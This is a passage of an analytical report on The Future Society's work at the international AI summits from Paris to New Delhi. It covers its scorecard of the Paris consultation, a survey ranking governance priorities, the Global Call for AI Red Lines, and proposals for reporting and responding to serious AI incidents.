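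| Scientific cooperation on AI risks | The safety report, begun after Bletchley | A mention in the joint statement |
| Report card on company commitments | Signatories "note" the commitments | Any check on the companies |
| Clear thresholds for oversight | Nothing in the joint statement | The thresholds |

The safety report is the most doubtful of the successes credited to the consultation. Governments had backed it in November 2023, ten months before the consultation opened, and the French organisers moved its presentation out of the official programme. The report is useful, but it was already on its way, so Paris did not implement a recommendation by receiving it. Other successes are doubtful for the same reason. The contact groups had started work in the summer of 2024, and the organisers were not due to receive the consultation's findings until December. Where an outcome matches a request,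 the organisers may have listened, or both sides may simply have had the same idea.

Launching an initiative is also far from delivering it. The MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* reports that Current AI started with $400 million, 16% of the $2.5 billion it aimed to raise over five years. That is still more than most summit announcements can show. In the joint statement, governments only "recognize" the need for the observatories on work. If TFS gave both initiatives full marks within its total of 8.25, giving them half marks until they were running would lower the score to 48%.

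Weighting matters more. The three gaps concern rules and scrutiny, which might have imposed constraints, while the successes mostly provide money and information. If each gap represented one deliverable that scored zero, counting those three double would lower the result from 8.25 out of 15 (55%) to 8.25 out of 18 (46%). There is some reason to give them extra weight, because civil society organisations that TFS helped to survey later that month ranked binding prohibitions and independent audits highest.

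TFS was also grading a list it had helped write, for a summit whose hosts had been its partners. It had reason to show that the consultation it co-organised had achieved something but also, as a campaigner, to find the work unfinished. A score of just over half suits both purposes. This does not imply bad faith, and a think tank that wanted to flatter the French presidency would not have singled out company accountability as a failure. But a score from an outside grader using published criteria for each deliverable would have been more useful.

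In April, Iliadis co-signed *10 AI Governance Priorities*, which gives a more careful judgement. In it, Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025) write that Paris "partly addressed" the gaps in governance, citing Current AI, the observatories and the leaderboard. They add that major risks will probably remain unchecked without concrete, enforceable mechanisms.

### A retreat, or a better agenda

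The people who had valued Bletchley for its attention to extreme risks were dismayed by Paris. RUSI wrote that the safety community had expected the organisers to respect the process begun at Bletchley even if priorities shifted. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports extreme disappointment among civil society organisations that had been enthusiastic about the first summit, because the capabilities and risks of frontier models had grown greatly since then. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had criticised Bletchley for neglecting present harms, was also unhappy with Paris. She told Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on earlier safety commitments and contained no tools for holding technology companies accountable.

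Others thought the agenda had improved. Birhane wrote in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* that the summit was progress in the right direction, with a more diverse group of participants and several of the most timely issues under discussion. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital cared little who had signed the statement. He valued the institutions and money that came out of Paris, such as Current AI and a coalition on sustainable AI, far more than the statement itself. This is a fair point, since the texts from previous summits were not binding.

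Participation did not widen as much as attendance. In *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities*, Komaitis (2025) argued that summit organisers needed to rethink how stakeholders take part and what role they play. More than 80 experts had signed a call from Renaissance Numérique for a more meaningful role for civil society. TFS recorded the same gap, even though it had co-run what it called the most extensive consultation for any AI summit. The people consulted that autumn did not gain a say in the February summit by contributing ideas.

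The evidence supports each camp on its own subject, since Paris did more than Bletchley on work, energy and public interest AI, and less on severe risks. TFS's list of successes and gaps follows this division fairly closely, apart from the safety report, which Paris inherited. But the French did not have to neglect severe risks to cover the other subjects. A summit with five work streams and around a hundred side events had room for an official session on the safety report, which France had supported.

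The camps disagreed less about the companies than it sounded. RUSI objected that nobody in Paris had followed up the Seoul promises, and Birhane objected that the summit had overlooked the concentration of corporate power. A report card would have partly answered both objections, and the organisers could easily have produced a first edition by naming the companies that had missed the Seoul deadline.

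## What The Future Society sought from India and later summits

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. TFS wanted governments there to start defining red lines for AI and to check whether companies had kept their earlier promises. The governments instead endorsed a set of voluntary principles. TFS had also been taking its case to the United Nations since September 2025, and it was asking national governments to prepare for serious AI incidents.

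### A new theme every time

The summit's theme changes with its host. Earlier summits were about safety and then action, and India chose "impact". On its summit site, IndiaAI, the government stressed the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies, job disruption and growing energy use. In April 2025 civil society groups were preparing for a summit that November, but it took place in February 2026.

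New themes have brought in subjects that Bletchley neglected, but promises that fall due under the next host may go unchecked. The French organisers did not follow up on the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul, and India had no duty to ask about them a year later. Without a secretariat, nobody keeps a list of what each participant has promised, so a company that misses a deadline will hear about it at the next summit only if the new host chooses to raise it.

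In the April 2025 survey report, Iliadis, Jeanmaire and colleagues asked the Indian organisers to set up a way of verifying that participants had fulfilled earlier safety commitments, with public reporting on progress and gaps. They did not say who would do the reporting. The "troika" of hosts that Velasco and colleagues proposed would be a better candidate than a single host, which has little reason to embarrass its guests.

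The table lists the different requests TFS made to each body. They come from the survey report, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (a campaign Iliadis helped to lead), and the December 2025 Athens Roundtable.

| Subject | AI summits | UN and other international bodies | National governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Set up working groups to define them, and endorse a first set in New Delhi | Agree on definitions at a UN dialogue in Geneva, then open treaty talks | Write them into law, license advanced systems and punish violations |
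| Company promises | Report on which earlier commitments companies have kept | Develop common verification standards and share audit results | Require outside audits and protect whistleblowers |
| Incidents | Agree crisis protocols that say when to intervene | Share reports through secure channels | Require reports of severe incidents and rehearse the response |

### How 44 organisations ranked the options

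The survey began at the side event in Paris on 11 February 2025, where 61 participants submitted proposals on a polling platform. The organisers condensed these into fifteen priorities and then ten. Between 15 and 25 February, 44 research institutes, think tanks and advocacy groups ranked the ten. First place earned ten points, second place nine, and so on, and each priority's score is its average across all the organisations.

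| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| Legally binding red lines | 7.25 |
| Independent audits, with penalties for breaking safety commitments | 6.52 |
| Crisis management and rapid response | 5.98 |
| Whistleblower protection | 5.27 |
| A strong role for civil society | 4.73 |
| Support for the network of safety institutes | 4.36 |
| Regular scientific reports on risk | 4.21 |
| "AI for Good" projects | 3.77 |
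| Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| Regular AI summits | 3.16 |

If every organisation had ranked every option, the ten scores would add up to 55. They add up to 48.82, so some organisations left options out, and a low score can mean that organisations either ranked an option low or didn't rank it. The report describes the support for binding measures as "overwhelming consensus", which is too strong, because a score of 7.25 corresponds to an average place between third and fourth if every organisation ranked the option. Jeanmaire and colleagues are more careful elsewhere, calling the sample modest and the ranking a starting point.

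The last-place ranking of summits is awkward for an organisation that had just spent months working on one. The groups did not necessarily oppose summits, since something had to come last, and the option specified summits modelled on environmental conferences, which some may have disliked. Still, the organisers recruited respondents through civil society networks within days of the Paris summit, and although one would expect such people to value these meetings, they preferred almost any concrete measure to another one.

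### From red lines as an idea to a campaign

TFS made the top-ranked option its main international campaign. It published a three-part explainer, and *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* condenses it for the OECD's site. The explainer distinguishes red lines on how people use AI from red lines on how AI systems behave. The first kind would, for example, bar a police force from running mass surveillance, even with a system capable of it. The second would require developers to build systems that never give practical help with a biological weapon, however a user words the request.

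To define a red line, policymakers and experts would first identify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then work through the cases in between until few remain unresolved. This is fairly easy for self-replication, because copying is an identifiable event. "Power-seeking" is harder to define. A tentative definition in the explainer covers actions that leave a system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", but that might also include an agent renting extra servers at its user's request.

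Developers would then have to show in advance, with high confidence, that their systems will not cross the line, much as a nuclear operator must prove a plant safe before starting it. The explainer concedes that developers of many systems built on current language models "probably" cannot do this, and accepts that they would have to redesign those systems. This is consistent, but it weakens the campaign's political case. The Global Call presents red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. States may well agree that AI must not help anyone build a biological weapon, but they are much less likely to agree on a standard of proof that today's leading products would fail.

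The campaign launched the Global Call on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It names Iliadis as a lead organiser, with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, so its position can be firmly attributed to her. The campaign urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu and missed their deadline, has also signed. The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, so the call is easier to sign but reveals less about what the signatories would accept.

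The organisers proposed that a group of willing countries promote the idea in the G7, G20 and BRICS, and that the UN's new scientific panel publish a brief on which red lines are clear and verifiable. States would endorse a first set in New Delhi, building on the thresholds companies had promised in Seoul. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, planned for Geneva in July 2026, would refine the list. By the end of that year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would launch them. For enforcement, the organisers envisaged a treaty, national regulators and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Future Society followed the call with *How to Set Red Lines in the Real World*, which sets out priorities for turning shared principles into enforceable limits.

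People close to the campaign were more cautious about treaties. At the Athens Roundtable in London on 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines privately. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), they broadly agreed that the most practical route was to work through existing coalitions and laws rather than wait for a universal agreement. Governments could write red lines into procurement contracts and sector rules, or adapt model laws. This approach is hard to reconcile with a global deadline a year away, though TFS could pursue both.

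The participants also discussed who would check the companies. In one proposal, governments set the acceptable level of risk and license private certifiers to test models against it, and a developer whose model fails could lose its licence to operate. Product safety certification works similarly. This would be better than companies judging themselves, but certifiers would have a reason to be lenient if developers chose and paid them.

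By mid-2026 the campaign had held six workshops in five countries. It reports that the same six dangers came up "independently" at each: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among six unconnected groups would be, because the campaign convened all the workshops. The London workshop also named two dangers that are not among the six, AI control of critical infrastructure and threats to human rights and justice.

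### Incident reporting and crisis preparedness

At a second closed session in London, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed serious AI incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* describes the resulting recommendations as ideas with notable support, not as a consensus.

The experts could not agree on what counts as an incident. Some definitions cover only proven harm, while others include near misses. Some leave out deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, such as fraud with deepfakes. The experts also disagreed about slow, diffuse effects such as mass job losses. TFS recommends a broad legal definition, with duties that depend on severity. Companies would have to report severe incidents immediately and could report near misses voluntarily.

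Governments would collect the reports in national databases, and India had recently announced plans for one. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that TFS also asked the US government for a database in December 2025. Several other research organisations have supported the idea. Regulators would consult the safety institutes when interpreting the reports, because the institutes have no enforcement powers but do have expertise that many regulators lack. Trusted intermediaries would pass anonymised lessons between companies, which would need protection from competition law to take part.

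In the earlier example, criminals use an American model to break into hospital computers in several countries. Under these proposals, the developer would report to its own regulator at once, Singapore would record the attacks on its hospitals, and the governments would connect the two reports through a secure channel. The developer might also have a "circuit breaker", a preset trigger that halts the system when the risk passes a certain level. But someone would still have to decide that the case is too big for one country. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found that no operational criteria exist for this decision. They proposed a common framework that would let each government respond within its own laws. One of them, Caio Machado of TFS, also co-wrote the follow-up report announced in the Berkman Klein Center's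 *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026). That report proposes six pillars for a system of this kind.

Reports are of little use if nobody is ready to act on them, and TFS found that many organisations have never tested their response plans. Aviation and nuclear operators, by contrast, must rehearse theirs. TFS wants developers to prove that they can respond before they release a high-risk system, and governments to hold emergency powers with explicit conditions for using them. Some of the experts in London objected that requirements imposed before any harm has occurred are speculative and politically fragile. TFS mostly disagreed and recommended that companies document plausible incidents in advance.

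Disclosure is the weakest part of the scheme. The experts recognised that punishment discourages companies from reporting, voluntary systems miss serious harms, and compulsory ones attract reports written only to comply. Grading duties by severity helps with the volume of reports, but the company usually learns of an incident first and first judges its severity, even though it has the most to lose from the cases it must report. Whistleblower protection, which TFS also recommends, would address this conflict of interest more directly than a better definition.

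Even so, the incident proposals look more achievable than the red lines. Two countries can share warnings without agreeing on what to ban, and The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) argues that incident data would later show where new red lines are needed. Case studies in Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggest that governments respond to crises best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring systems. This is another reason to start early, since building these after an AI disaster would take time.

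### What governments endorsed in New Delhi

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) starts from an Indian principle, translated as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and calls for further international cooperation. MeriTalk lists the declaration's seven pillars. One is "secure and trusted AI", and the other six deal with sharing AI resources more widely, growth that benefits society, scientific research, empowering people through access to AI, developing skills, and building efficient and resilient systems.

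No pillar is devoted to red lines, risk thresholds or incident reporting, and only "secure and trusted AI" is an obvious place for them. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the contents as voluntary principles. The campaign's definition of a red line requires enforcement, so the New Delhi summit did not take the step the Global Call had planned for it.

The declaration did better at winning support. India announced 88 endorsements on 21 February, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, counted 86 countries and two international organisations, as Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* reports, though some headlines gave the figure as 88 countries. Vikaspedia gives a later total of 91. The United States and the United Kingdom both signed, after refusing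 to in Paris, and so did China, Russia and Iran. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) infers that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. If so, TFS faces a hard choice, because its campaign wants to remove the voluntary terms that brought the United States back.

Indian firms and leading frontier developers also endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One commitment concerns data on how people use AI. The other, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, concerns tests of how well systems work across languages and cultures. Both are useful, particularly in India, but Fortune (2026) is generous in describing them as "a pair of safety commitments", because neither follows up the thresholds for severe risk that companies had promised in Seoul.

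TFS took part in the summit and its side events, which it summarised in *Key Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, and the red lines campaign held a workshop in Delhi that week. Other groups had more trouble being heard. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) credit India with a less Western agenda and note that the summit recorded 600,000 participants, but also report criticism of corporate capture and of the physical exclusion of civil society. Jeanmaire and colleagues had asked for transparent arrangements to give civil society equitable representation.

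### Whether the summits are worth holding

A month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute (2026), which had signed the civil society communique after Bletchley, asked whether groups like itself should engage with the summits at all. It argued that endorsing voluntary regimes can create "the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. It found the formal commitments too narrow, because they address future risks from the most advanced systems and largely leave out labour, competition and children's safety. It also thought talk of collective solutions was out of touch with rising authoritarianism around the world.

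The charge of illusion fits the summits' record well. Nobody at the Paris summit checked whether companies had kept their Seoul promises, and by the New Delhi summit the companies were making different ones. But voluntary promises do not always take the place of law. California turned part of the Seoul commitments into law, and its legislators could point to a practice the industry had already accepted. The experts in London also wanted regulators to use company frameworks, by measuring whether developers keep to their own limits.

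The argument for keeping a regular forum is that summits can be useful before anyone agrees on details. The London participants thought that past summits had built political momentum and shared expectations without needing full technical or legal answers, and they saw future ones as promising places to launch red lines on specific issues. Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, noticed more emphasis in New Delhi on global cooperation and shared tools. Smaller groups, such as the Global Call's "coalition of the willing", can move faster. But a small group of allies would probably leave out China or the United States, and the London participants considered cooperation between those two a precondition for any universal red line on loss of control.

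TFS attends the summits but does not depend on them. It prefers strengthening existing international forums to creating new ones, and it expects enforcement to come from regulators, standards bodies and courts. This only partly answers AI Now's objection. TFS's agenda goes beyond distant risks to include children's safety and human rights, but its participation still lends some legitimacy to meetings where its main requests have been ignored. If another summit passes without any account of whether earlier promises were kept, the argument for staying away will be much stronger.

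### Geneva and the 2026 deadline

After New Delhi, the campaign looked to the UN Global Dialogue. On 3 July 2026 Global Partners Digital (2026) was still urging the Dialogue's co-chairs to include red lines in the official outcomes and to carry them forward between meetings, so their inclusion was evidently not secure. The UN has the broad membership that a universal prohibition needs, but some of the experts in London feared that non-democratic states might block or dilute any standard in its talks on autonomous weapons.

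The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* saw another opportunity in France's presidency of the G7, which runs until the end of 2026. France named AI safety as a priority for its presidency in February. In its advice on incidents, The Future Society (TFS) wanted like-minded states to coordinate their positions before major forums, which a small group like the G7 could do. But TFS also wanted such coalitions to include governments from the Global South, and the G7 has no members from there.

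The Global Call's deadline is the end of December 2026, and governments will almost certainly miss it. The last meeting on the list the London participants drew up is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and its American hosts are unlikely to sponsor binding limits.

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Swiss President Guy Parmelin has said it will focus on international law and good governance, according to CyberPeace's *India's Technological Conscience in the Wake of AI Impact Summit, 2026*. This is the series' fourth change of emphasis since Bletchley, but the theme suits TFS better than India's did. A host interested in law could reasonably begin by asking which companies have kept their Seoul commitments, though no rule requires Switzerland to do so.
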